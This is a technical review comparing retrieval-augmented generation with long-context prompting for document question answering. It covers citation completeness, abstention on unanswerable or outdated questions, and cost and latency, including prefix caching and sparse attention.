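Banerjee and colleagues also use a joint score, which counts a response only if the answer is right and the model cited every line needed for it. Extra citations cost nothing, so the evidence part resembles recall more than precision. In the news test, models that received all the right articles got these results:

| Model | Questions | Right answer | All needed lines cited | Both |
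|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 86% | 36% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 78% | 40% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 88.5% | 35% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 54% | 3% | 2% |

Most of the correct answers came with incomplete evidence. The model typically cited one of the facts and left out another. A reader who checked the source might then reject a correct answer, as with "250 hours" cited only to page 41.

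With four retrieved chunks, the joint scores look similar or better, at 34% for GPT-5, 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are misleading because the scoring doesn't require the model to cite facts that the search missed, which have no line numbers in the input. The search found all the needed facts for only 14% of the questions, so at most 14% of responses could have cited everything. The two approaches also started from different collections, so this test doesn't show which one produces better citations.

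### One line in a million characters

Another experiment hid evidence in book text of 10,000 to a million characters (roughly 250,000 tokens, about a quarter of the largest context windows). In one example, the text includes a line about Stuart having been vegan for years, and the model is asked which character cannot eat brandade, a dish made with salt cod. The model has to name Stuart and cite the line.

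At a million characters, Gemini 3 Flash gave the right answer and cited the right line in 93% of cases, GPT-5 in 81%, and the older GPT-4.1 in 62%. When the question mentioned fish instead of brandade, the figures were 100%, 94% and 81%. Each figure comes from only 16 cases, so a single case shifts it by about six percentage points. Still, the strongest models could clearly point to a single line in a very long text.

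A harder version added a second line stating that brandade contains fish, and the model had to cite both lines. The table shows how often each model cited each line, across all lengths.

| Model | Line about the character | Line about the dish |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 80.8% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |
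| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |

Banerjee and colleagues treat a missing citation as a failure to retrieve the line. But the prompt asked for all lines "the answer is based on", and a model that already knew what brandade is could answer without the second line, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have cited exactly what it used. The results fit either explanation. The news test suggests that prior knowledge isn't the only reason for missing citations, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also left out evidence there, and the missing facts came from particular articles.

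### Does asking for citations improve the answer?

In 2024, asking for citations usually made answers worse. On the LongCite benchmark, GPT-4o's correctness fell from 78.2 to 69.4 when it had to cite, though Claude 3 Sonnet lost less than a point. Training models to cite had the opposite effect. An 8B model trained on answers with citations scored 71.7 on correctness, compared with 67.6 for one trained on the same questions and answers without them. Zhang and colleagues compared responses from a similar pair of 9B models by hand and found that the one trained to cite made up less and drew on the whole text, while the other relied more on the beginning.

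Banerjee and colleagues found that, in the book test, asking Claude Sonnet and Gemini models for line numbers raised their accuracy by 9 to 19 points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, without special training. The gains came mostly on questions that needed an extra inference. At 500,000 characters, Gemini 3 Flash went from 11 right answers out of 16 to all 16. GPT-4o again got worse, dropping from 14 out of 16 to 7 at 200,000 characters. GPT-5 scored near the top whether or not it was asked for line numbers.

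In the book test, only the citing prompt told the model to answer entirely from the text and allowed it to reply that the text had no answer. The news test better isolates the effect of citing because its prompts differed only in the citation field. In that test, when asked to cite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered seven more of the 50 questions correctly and GPT-5 two more, while Gemini 3 Flash answered one fewer. On a larger set of 200 questions, citing lowered the scores of two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B from 75% to 54% and a small Nemotron model from 75.5% to 48.2%. Weaker models seem to have trouble answering and citing at the same time.

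Citing probably helps because it makes a model look for evidence before it answers. The format in the book test put the line numbers before the answer. On questions with an extra inference, a prompt that asked for a few sentences of reasoning and no citations beat the citing prompt by 27 points on average. Adding the same request for reasoning to the citing prompt gained 12 points. A developer who wants both accuracy and citations should ask for some reasoning as well, at least with the models in this test.

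### Right document, unsupported claims

*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the newest models in this literature, on 47 questions about scientific papers. The organizers of a research competition supplied ten documents for each question, some of them irrelevant. Both models read all ten in full. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, read chunks that a hybrid search had picked from the same ten.

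| System | Cited documents that were relevant | Claims supported by the cited documents | Claims supported by any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, retrieved chunks | 76.6% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.5, full documents | 90.4% | 41.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full documents | 100.0% | 52.8% | 55.3% |

The competition calls the first column citation precision, but it only measures whether the model chose relevant documents. A relevant document may still not support the claim it is cited for, as the second column shows. For GPT-5.5, about 14% of claims had support in one of the ten documents but not in any that the model cited. For another 44%, the judge found no support in any of the ten.

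Michaels and Johnson infer that the two large models recognized the right papers and then answered mostly from memory. This explanation fits the figures, but the experiment changed the model along with the input, so the difference may not come from retrieval at all. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may also have missed support for some claims because it had to check them against long documents. It used the RAGAS measures, which correlate only moderately with human ratings, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones in this study.

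A third system added two filters to the Gemma pipeline, one to drop weak chunks before the model answered and one to delete unsupported citations afterwards. Support by the cited documents rose only from 74.1% to 75.8%, which was not statistically significant, and the share of relevant documents among those cited fell to 69.2%.

### Precision, recall and complete evidence

The table shows which comparisons gave both approaches the same documents and the same model.

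| Comparison | Same documents? | Same model? | Better citations | Better answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Retrieval | Whole text, slightly |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Retrieval | Whole text |
| Banerjee and colleagues, research papers | Yes | Yes | Retrieval | Whole papers, where an answer exists |
| Banerjee and colleagues, news | No | Yes | Not comparable | Whole articles |
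| Michaels and Johnson | Yes | No | Full documents for relevance, retrieval for support | Full documents |

In all three comparisons that kept both the same, retrieval gave better citations and whole texts gave better answers. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Banerjee and colleagues report precision and recall separately for retrieved passages, but the LongCite figures allow a partial calculation. For a given F1, recall is lowest when precision is perfect, which means that

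recall ≥ F1 / (2 − F1).

With retrieved sentences, GLM-4 had an F1 of 79.1%, so its recall was at least 65.4%, slightly above the 64.6% it achieved with the whole text. Retrieval very probably raised precision too, since precision could have fallen below the whole-text figure of 72.0% only if recall had risen to about 88%.

Whole documents can lead to more complete citations, which is a separate matter from precision. In the news test, models given ten retrieved chunks could have cited all the evidence for at most 28% of the questions, because the search missed some of the facts for the rest. With the right articles in the context window, GPT-5 cited all the evidence for 36% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash for 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for only 10%, so models don't always cite the evidence in their window.

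None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect recall on MRCR suggests it would have less trouble finding the right line in a long input, which could shrink retrieval's lead. But MRCR requires a model to copy only one passage, and the most common fault in the newer results is leaving out a second passage that should also be cited.

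## What happens when the documents lack the answer or contradict the model?

Suppose a user asks how often to change the fuel filter on a compressor, but the manual gives no answer because the compressor is electric and has no fuel filter. The model should abstain. With retrieval, it receives ten chunks about other filters, because a top-k search returns the *k* best matches, however poor. It could receive the same ten chunks if the manual did cover fuel filters and the search had missed the page, so the chunks don't show whether the manual lacks the answer or the search failed to find it.

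A model with the whole document in its window could in principle determine that the answer is missing. But it also reads every passage that nearly fits, and any of these might lead it to answer anyway. We therefore expect more needless refusals with retrieval, which can miss the relevant passage, and more unsupported answers with long context.

### Refusals in the scientific-paper test

Banerjee and colleagues' test on research papers had 38 questions that the papers could answer and 12 that they could not. The table shows how often each model refused to answer.

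| Model | Answerable, whole papers | Answerable, three paragraphs | Unanswerable, whole papers | Unanswerable, three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16% | 32% | 33% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13% | 24% | 17% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13% | 32% | 42% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 37% | 42% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16% | 40% | 50% | 67% |

On answerable questions, every model refused about twice as often with retrieved paragraphs as with whole papers. Many of the extra refusals were reasonable because the search had missed the relevant text. In the larger test, adding titles to the paragraphs improved the search, and refusals of answerable questions fell by 5 to 9 points.

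All five models also refused more of the unanswerable questions with retrieval. They may have been better at recognizing missing answers, or they may just have refused more questions overall. Subtracting the refusal rate on answerable questions from the rate on unanswerable ones helps to separate these explanations, because the difference would be about zero for a model that refused at random. The 12 unanswerable questions are too few for this comparison, but Banerjee and colleagues also tested three open-weight models on 150 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions.

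| Model | Input | Answerable refused | Unanswerable refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Whole papers | 8.7% | 42.0% | 33.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Three paragraphs | 32.7% | 64.0% | 31.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Whole papers | 6.7% | 36.0% | 29.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Three paragraphs | 33.3% | 66.0% | 32.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Whole papers | 12.0% | 42.0% | 30.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Three paragraphs | 21.3% | 32.0% | 10.7 |

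Retrieval made GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.2 more likely to refuse any question, but not noticeably better at choosing which ones to refuse. It made Nemotron much worse at choosing.

### How needless refusals raise a total score

If a share *u* of the questions has no answer, a system's average score is

total = (1 − *u*) × *A* + *u* × *B*,

where *A* is its score on answerable questions and *B* its score on unanswerable ones. A system that refuses often loses some of *A* and gains some of *B*. The table shows the result for GPT-5, using the version of retrieval that includes titles and abstracts.

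| Input | Answerable (38) | Unanswerable (12) | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 0.605 | 0.083 | 0.480 |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 0.553 | 0.583 | 0.550 |

Providing whole papers gave higher scores on answerable questions, but retrieval gave higher scores overall. With these scores, retrieval has the higher average when more than about 9% of the questions are unanswerable, and 24% were in this test. For Gemini 3 Flash, that threshold is about 42%. A program that refused every question would score 0.24 on this test.

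The exact figures warrant some caution because the refusal counts and the grades don't fully match. When given whole papers, GPT-5 declined to answer four of the 12 unanswerable questions but received credit for only one.

A developer should weight the two kinds of question by how often users ask them. Someone searching a company archive may often ask about things nobody wrote down, while a lawyer reviewing a standard contract may rarely do so.

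### Does a longer input make models abstain less?

In LaRA, models from 2024 abstained correctly more often with retrieval than with whole documents, and the gap was wider at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Two studies from 2026 suggest the same, though neither is strong evidence.

*MemoryDocDataSet* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of invented legal scenarios, each with five conversations and three to five real documents of 20,000 to 50,000 tokens. Of the 160 test questions, 32 have a false premise or no answer, such as one about an agreement that nobody signed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to reply with a special word when it could not answer.

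| Input | Correct abstentions | Number out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| First 4,096 tokens | 0.938 | 30 |
| First 60,000 tokens | 0.844 | 27 |
| Chunks retrieved from conversations | 0.938 | 30 |
| Chunks retrieved from documents | 1.000 | 32 |
| Chunks retrieved from both | 0.969 | 31 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that a very long input makes a model more likely to invent answers. But the model given 60,000 tokens abstained correctly on only three fewer questions than the one given 4,096, a difference that could easily be chance. The longer input also could not hold all the documents in full, so the experiment did not test reading the whole collection.

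The study doesn't report how often the model abstained on questions that did have answers. Retrieval from documents alone had a perfect abstention score but the lowest overall answer score of the six systems tested, as we would expect if it abstained too often. The reference answers are also doubtful. When Xie and colleagues had a model check them under strict instructions, it accepted only about 40% as clearly supported by the evidence.

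*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* has far more unanswerable questions, 286, about patient histories averaging 35,000 tokens. Each question was built around hospital admissions that resemble what it describes but don't support its premise. On average, four small models correctly abstained 14.8% of the time with the full history and 28.7% to 33.5% of the time with the three retrieval methods.

One of the four, Mistral 7B, gave no valid answer to most questions when given the full history, and the study counts those failures as errors. Without Mistral, the averages are 14.0% for the full history and 22% to 25% for retrieval. Another model, Qwen3-8B, did about equally well with the full history and with retrieval.

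The study also gave models only the most recent part of each history, up to 7,000 tokens, without any search. Correct abstention averaged 30.7%, about the same as with retrieval. Much of retrieval's advantage here may therefore come from showing the model less text, and so fewer near misses, rather than from finding better passages. All these rates are low, and results from models this small are weak evidence about the leading ones.

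### Labeling whether the input is sufficient

An unsupported answer has different causes depending on whether the model had the evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases by labeling whether each input has sufficient context, meaning that the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. Labeling doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can do it while running.

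The context "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A context that contradicts itself is insufficient unless it also contains enough information to resolve the contradiction.

To label inputs automatically, Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro list the smaller questions that an answer would depend on, answer each from the text, and then give a verdict. Its verdicts matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples, compared with 81% for checking whether the text contained the reference answer.

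The next table shows what three leading models of 2024 did with the 52 examples that people had labeled insufficient.

| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

With sufficient context, the same models were wrong 3% to 14% of the time. Better search would therefore prevent many wrong answers, but not all.

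A system could refuse whenever the context is labeled insufficient, but it would lose some correct answers. On three standard datasets, models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context, by guessing between two options or filling a gap from parametric knowledge. Joren and colleagues instead combined the label with the model's estimate of its confidence, and had the system abstain when the combined score was too low. Among the answers the system gave, the share that were correct rose by 2% to 10%. Somebody who needs grounded answers, though, loses little when a system withholds a correct guess.

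Training was less successful. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on examples where a fifth of the answers, all from cases with insufficient context, had been replaced with "I don't know." After training, the model abstained on 2.2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8%, and gave more wrong answers.

The label can also be wrong when the retrieved text omits an exception. If a search returns only the compressor's maintenance table, "500 hours" looks like a plausible answer to the quarry question, because nothing in the table mentions dust. A labeler could well call the table sufficient without noticing that the exception is missing.

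### More searching can mean fewer correct abstentions

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 newer models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The models could search the game's wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 were about features that the wiki documented only after that date. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The retrieved pages were good distractors because they covered leather, iron, gold and diamond armor.

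| Method | Correct abstentions | Answer accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to three searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Thakur and colleagues found that retrieval greatly increased abstention on questions where abstaining was right. This seems to contradict Joren and colleagues, who found that models abstain less once they have documents, but that study counted abstentions on all questions, including those that the documents had made answerable.

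Letting the model search again when it judged the first results inadequate lowered correct abstention by ten points and hardly improved accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. Giving the model ten chunks instead of five also reduced correct abstention, as did adding query rewriting and reranking together. These changes are meant to find more relevant text, and when the documents lack the answer, the most relevant text is about something similar.

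Larger and newer models did not abstain correctly more often. A small model trained to abstain did so on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues did not test long-context prompting.

Repeated searching may work better when the model can see that a search found no match. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three datasets, then compared a search with explicit keyword conditions against a hybrid search. The keyword conditions raised the refusal rate from 76.7% to 82.8% and cut unsupported wrong answers from 12.8% to 8.3%. The researchers think repeated failures to match the conditions suggest that the evidence is missing, while a hybrid search may still return related passages. But a failed keyword match doesn't prove the evidence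 is missing, because the document might use a different word.

### When a document contradicts the model

Sometimes the documents contain an answer that conflicts with what the model learned in training. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with a variant of their two-line book test. One line said that a character was vegan, and the other said, falsely, that falafel contains minced lamb. To answer, the model had to treat the false line as true and conclude that the character could not eat falafel. A model that relied on its training instead would find no character who fitted the question. The table compares this variant with the original version, in which the second line was true.

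| Average across models | True second line | False second line | Fall in points | Fall in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 76.2% | 69.2% | 7.0 | 9% |
| Right answer and both lines cited | 49.9% | 44.0% | 5.9 | 12% |

Answer accuracy lost more points than the joint score, but the joint score fell more in proportion because it drops both when a model answers wrongly and when it answers correctly without citing both lines. Of the right answers, 65.5% cited both lines when the second line was true and 63.6% when it was false. If that share had stayed the same, the joint score would still have fallen by 4.6 points, so wrong answers account for most of the 5.9-point fall and weaker citation for only about 1.3 points.

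When the documents contradicted the model, the average gap between answering correctly and citing the evidence narrowed slightly, from 26.3 to 25.2 points, although Banerjee and colleagues write that contradiction widens it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 points of answer accuracy, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were the most stable. All the models read the long text directly, so the test doesn't show whether retrieval would make them more or less faithful to it.

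Following the document is sometimes the wrong behavior. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and mixed that passage with four others that lacked the answer. It counted only abstention as correct, whereas Banerjee and colleagues would have counted an answer based on the altered passage as a success. Instructing small models to abstain did not work.

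The better behavior depends on the documents. If a manufacturer sets a filter interval of 400 hours, the user needs that figure even if most compressors use 500. But the user needs a warning if the manual misprints the interval as 5,000 hours. In both cases, the model could give the manual's figure, cite the page and mention that the figure is unusual.

### When documents disagree or are out of date

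Collections often contain several versions of the same document. Suppose a folder holds an old compressor manual with an interval of 500 hours and a revised one with 400. The two tables use almost the same words, so there is little to make a search rank the new one higher. If the search retrieves only the old table, the model has no evidence of a conflict and cites a real page for an obsolete figure. Even if it retrieves both, the chunks may lack the dates that would show which is current. Long-context prompting supplies both manuals in full, but the model still has to detect the disagreement and work out which version applies.

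There is little direct evidence on this problem. MemoryDocDataSet has 32 test questions in which a later fact replaces an earlier one, such as a delivery deadline moved from June 1 to July 15. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure word overlap with the reference answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.329 with 60,000 tokens of text, 0.367 with chunks retrieved from both conversations and documents, and 0.233 with chunks from documents alone. The documents-only score was probably low because the updates often appeared in the conversations. With only 32 questions, the gap between the first two scores is too small to favor either approach.

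High recall scores on MRCR don't show that a model will handle this case either, because a user asking about a filter may not know that there are two manuals to tell apart.

Outdated documents cause a different error when the collection has no newer version to contradict them. In DeclineCraft, models often treated a feature's absence from the old wiki as proof that it did not exist. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would give 0 armor points (the real figure is 4), then offered the figure for golden armor. These denials were common in recent model families such as Qwen3.5. An employee who asks about last week's policy change could get a similar denial if the index was built last month. Telling the model the collection's date, and that newer things may exist, might help, but Thakur and colleagues have not tested this.

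## What does each approach cost?

Providers charge by the token, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. The cost of answering one question is

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price.

In the machine-manual test by Hamilton and colleagues, long context was more accurate than semantic search, but its input averaged 247,754 tokens per question, compared with 8,399. GPT-5.4 mini, the stronger of the two models, cost $0.75 per million input tokens. The input for one question therefore cost

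247,754 × $0.75 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.186 with long context, and

8,399 × $0.75 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.006 with semantic search.

Output cost $4.50 per million tokens, but the answers were about 150 tokens long, so output added less than a tenth of a cent per question with either approach. Averaged over both models, a question cost $0.118 with long context and $0.0045 with semantic search, so long context cost about 26 times as much.

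With GPT-5.4 mini, long context cost about $29 more than retrieval for all 162 questions and got 14 more of them right, which is about $2 per additional correct answer. A factory might pay $2 to avoid a wrong answer about an emergency stop, but a company that answers a million routine questions a month would pay about $180,000 more each month.

The ratio falls when the model writes more, because output costs the same with either approach. Providers such as Google also bill reasoning as output. If GPT-5.4 mini wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, the output would cost $0.0225, and long context would cost about 7 times as much as semantic search.

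### Prefix caching

A model answers each question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole input. For every token in each attention layer, it computes and stores a key vector, which attention uses for matching, and a value vector, which holds the information the token passes on. In the second stage, called decoding, the model writes the answer one token at a time and compares each new token with the stored keys.

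A token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same manual, prefill produces the same vectors for the manual, so the provider can store them and load them for the next question. The model then processes only what comes after the manual.

OpenAI's *API Pricing* lists cached input for GPT-5.4 mini at $0.075 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price. Caching the manuals cuts their input cost from $0.186 to $0.019 per question. Ignoring the cost of writing the cache, that is about 3 times the input cost of semantic search, down from about 30 times. This assumes semantic search gets no discount, because its passages change from question to question.

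Hamilton and colleagues supplied the manuals in the same order every time, as caching requires, but their cost figures match full-price billing for every token. Their cost ratio of 26 therefore applies to a system without caching.

Discounts on newer models are larger. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced prices 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's for new input and 60% lower for cached input. The table gives prices per million tokens in late 2026, from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Anthropic's *Pricing*. The write prices for Claude Fable 5.2 assume Anthropic's standard multipliers. The last column applies each model's prices to the token counts from the machine-manual test.

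| Model | Input | Cached input | Writing the cache | Output | Cached long context ÷ search, input only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $10 (30 minutes), $20 (12 hours) | $40 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $2.50 (30 minutes), $5 (12 hours) | $10 | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $10 (5 minutes), $16 (1 hour) | $40 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $5 (5 minutes), $8 (1 hour) | $20 | 1.5 |

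With Claude Fable 5.2, reading all three manuals from the cache costs less than sending 8,399 new tokens. But somebody has to pay for writing the cache first. If *n* questions share one cache, the average input cost per question is

*N* × *p* × (*w* + (*n* − 1) × *c*) / *n*,

where *N* is the length of the documents in tokens, *p* the normal input price, *w* the multiplier for writing and *c* the multiplier for reading. The next table shows how many times as much long context costs as semantic search under this formula, with *w* = 1.25.

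| Questions per cache | Reads at 1/10 of the price | Reads at 1/20 | Reads at 1/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Even at the largest discount, long context becomes cheaper than search only after 138 questions on the same cache. Caching saves money much sooner when compared with sending the whole text at full price each time. Anthropic calculates that it pays off after one read with a five-minute cache and two with a one-hour cache.

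Retrieval systems can also cache instructions that stay the same and the vectors for popular passages. *RAGCache* (2024) cached passage vectors and produced the first token of the answer up to four times faster than a standard retrieval setup.

### When caching saves little

Caching saves money only if another question about the same text arrives before the cache expires. Suppose somebody asks Claude Fable 5.2 one question an hour about the 80,000-token compressor manual. Without caching, the input for each question costs $0.64. With a five-minute cache, it costs $0.80, because each question includes the charge for writing a cache that expires before the next question.

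With GPT-6.2 Astra, a 12-hour cache would cut the input cost of twelve questions asked an hour apart from $7.68 without caching to $1.95. Sending the model only the ten chunks found by a search would cost $0.12 for all twelve questions.

Google charges by the hour to store cached tokens on some models. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro is $4.50 per million tokens per hour, so keeping the three machine manuals in the cache would cost $1.11 an hour, compared with $0.99 to send them once without caching. Google Cloud will start charging for cache writes on Gemini 4 on January 12, 2027.

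Frequent edits also reduce the savings from caching, because each edit means paying again to cache everything after the edited passage. Permissions reduce the savings too. If 50 employees each have access to a different set of files, the system may need 50 separate caches, each used by one person, unless the files everyone can see come first so that employees can share the cache for that part.

### Surcharges for long inputs

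Some providers charge more per token once an input passes a certain length. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input and cache prices when the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, and raises the output price by 50%. The higher prices apply to the whole request, so an input of 270,000 tokens costs $2.70, while one of 280,000 costs $5.60.

Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's standard prices apply to inputs under 272,000 tokens, so longer inputs probably still cost more. The three machine manuals fit under this limit, but adding a fourth manual of the same size would exceed it.

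Google's price for Gemini 3.1 Pro doubles from $2 to $4 per million input tokens above 200,000 tokens, although AI Central described that model's price as flat. Anthropic charges the same price per token at any length for its recent models. An input of 900,000 tokens costs $7.20 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $18 with GPT-6 Astra. The same text would cost $0.18 and $1.80, respectively, if read from the cache.

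### Cache-augmented generation

In *Don't Do RAG*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether caching could replace retrieval for small collections. Their method, cache-augmented generation, has a model process the whole collection once and stores the resulting vectors. For each question, the software loads these vectors and adds the question. It then removes the question's tokens so that the next question starts from the same stored vectors.

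The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own hardware, using Wikipedia passages from HotPotQA and from SQuAD, whose questions each concern a single passage. The table shows the average response time on HotPotQA in seconds, including the search.

| Method | 21,000 tokens | 43,000 tokens | 85,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text, no cache | 9.3 | 26.4 | 92.1 |
| Whole text, cached | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
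| Keyword search, 3 passages | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Embedding search, 3 passages | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Embedding search, 10 passages | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Caching made the whole-text approach about 40 times as fast on the largest collection. Chan and colleagues conclude that the cached approach is also more efficient than embedding search, which is true when the search passes on ten passages. With three passages, embedding search was about as fast as the cached approach on the middle collection and faster on the largest.

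The study used BERTScore, which compares embeddings to measure how similar an answer is to the reference answer. The cached whole text scored highest on five of the six collections. On the largest, it scored 0.741, while keyword search with five passages scored 0.754. The differences were small throughout, and a similar answer is not always correct, so the study is better evidence about speed than about accuracy.

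Chan and colleagues recommend the method for collections of manageable size, such as a small company's internal documents or a call center's list of common questions.

### Why generation slows as the input grows

Caching removes most of the prefill work, but with ordinary attention the model still compares each new token with everything in the window. In a test by Chan and colleagues, response time with caching rose from 0.9 to 2.3 seconds as the collection grew fourfold.

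Long inputs also take up memory, since each user's stored vectors need space. A provider keeps costs down by having the same processors answer many users at once. When inputs are longer, fewer users can share the processors, so each has to cover more of the hardware cost.

Belcak and colleagues, who propose selective reading partly because it costs less, measured the combined effect for three open-weight models. They ran the models on rented Nvidia H100 processors at $3.85 an hour each, using eight for the smallest model and sixteen for each of the others. The input was already cached, so the measurements cover only decoding. Every request generated 1,024 tokens, and they increased the number of simultaneous requests to find the highest total output.

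| Model | Cost per generated token, 256,000-token window compared with 16,000 |
|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.6 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.6 times |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 7 times |

The inputs varied in length up to the size of the window and averaged about half of it. A service whose inputs always filled the window would probably see a larger increase.

On a small local machine that handled one request at a time, several models took about twice as long to generate a token with the longest inputs. This increase was smaller than in a data center, which fits the idea that much of the extra cost there comes from serving fewer users at once.

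Customers of commercial models mostly don't see the added cost of decoding with a long input, because the price of an output token stays the same until the input is long enough to trigger a surcharge. Organizations that run their own models pay this cost directly. It matters most when the model reasons at length before answering. For a 150-token answer, decoding is a small part of the computation unless the input is cached.

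### What sparse attention changes

Sparse attention reduces computation by having each token attend to only a few thousand earlier tokens. NVIDIA's *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026) describes three steps: a component called the indexer quickly scores every earlier token, the model keeps the highest-scoring ones, and full attention runs only on those. This resembles the top-k search in RAG, except that it happens inside the model and makes a new selection for each token.

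Attention to the selected tokens no longer gets slower as the input grows, but scoring does, because the indexer still scores every token. NVIDIA compared prefill in two DeepSeek models at 128,000 tokens. In DeepSeek-R1, which uses ordinary attention, attention took 91% of the time in each layer. In V3.2, which uses sparse attention, scoring and selection took 47% and attention to the selected tokens took 24%.

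These are shares of two different totals, so they don't directly show how much time sparse attention saves. If the rest of the layer takes equally long in both models, the sparse layer needs about a third of the time. That would make long inputs much faster to process, but the processing time would still grow with their length.

Other designs use full attention in only some layers. Qwen 3 Coder Next uses it in one layer out of four, yet its cost rose the most in the measurements by Belcak and colleagues. This may be because the rest of the model needs very little compute, using only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, so any added attention work is a large relative increase.

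### How long users wait

Hamilton and colleagues measured the time from sending a question to receiving the complete answer.

| Method | Mean | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | 4.69 seconds | 2.82 seconds | 60.36 seconds |
| Keyword search | 5.09 seconds | 3.63 seconds | 47.48 seconds |
| Semantic search | 5.40 seconds | 4.00 seconds | 49.97 seconds |

The average time for long context was not statistically significantly different from that for keyword search (*p* = 0.335) or semantic search (*p* = 0.128). A few answers took close to a minute, which makes the averages hard to compare.

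Hamilton and colleagues mention caching, the time the search itself takes, and network variation as possible reasons why 30 times as much input caused no delay. Caching is plausible because every prompt contained the same manuals in the same order. If caching was the reason, OpenAI's discount for cached input should also have applied, and the actual cost of long context would have been well below the estimate.

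The result therefore doesn't show that long inputs are fast in general. The first question after a cache expires has to wait for the full prefill, which AI Central says can take more than two minutes when the window is full. Someone who asks only one question about a new set of contracts will always face this wait. The delay hardly matters for a report that runs overnight.

### The other costs of retrieval

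A retrieval system has costs beyond the price of the model's tokens. Indexing is usually the smallest of these. Hamilton and colleagues used an embedding model that costs $0.02 per million tokens, so embedding their three manuals cost about half a cent. The client described on HackerNoon had 6.1 billion tokens, which would cost $122 to embed at the same price.

Storage is also cheap. OpenAI charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day after the first gigabyte, so 100 gigabytes cost about $10 a day. Hamilton and colleagues left embedding and storage costs out of their comparison because they were too small to change the conclusion.

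The fee for each search can matter more. OpenAI's file search tool costs $2.50 per 1,000 searches, or $0.0025 each. Adding one search to each question would raise the cost of semantic search from $0.0070 to $0.0095 with GPT-5.4 mini, and from $0.0019 to $0.0044 with the cheaper GPT-5.4 nano. Long context without caching would then cost about 20 times as much as semantic search with mini and 11 times as much with nano, because the search fee is a larger share of the total when the model is cheaper.

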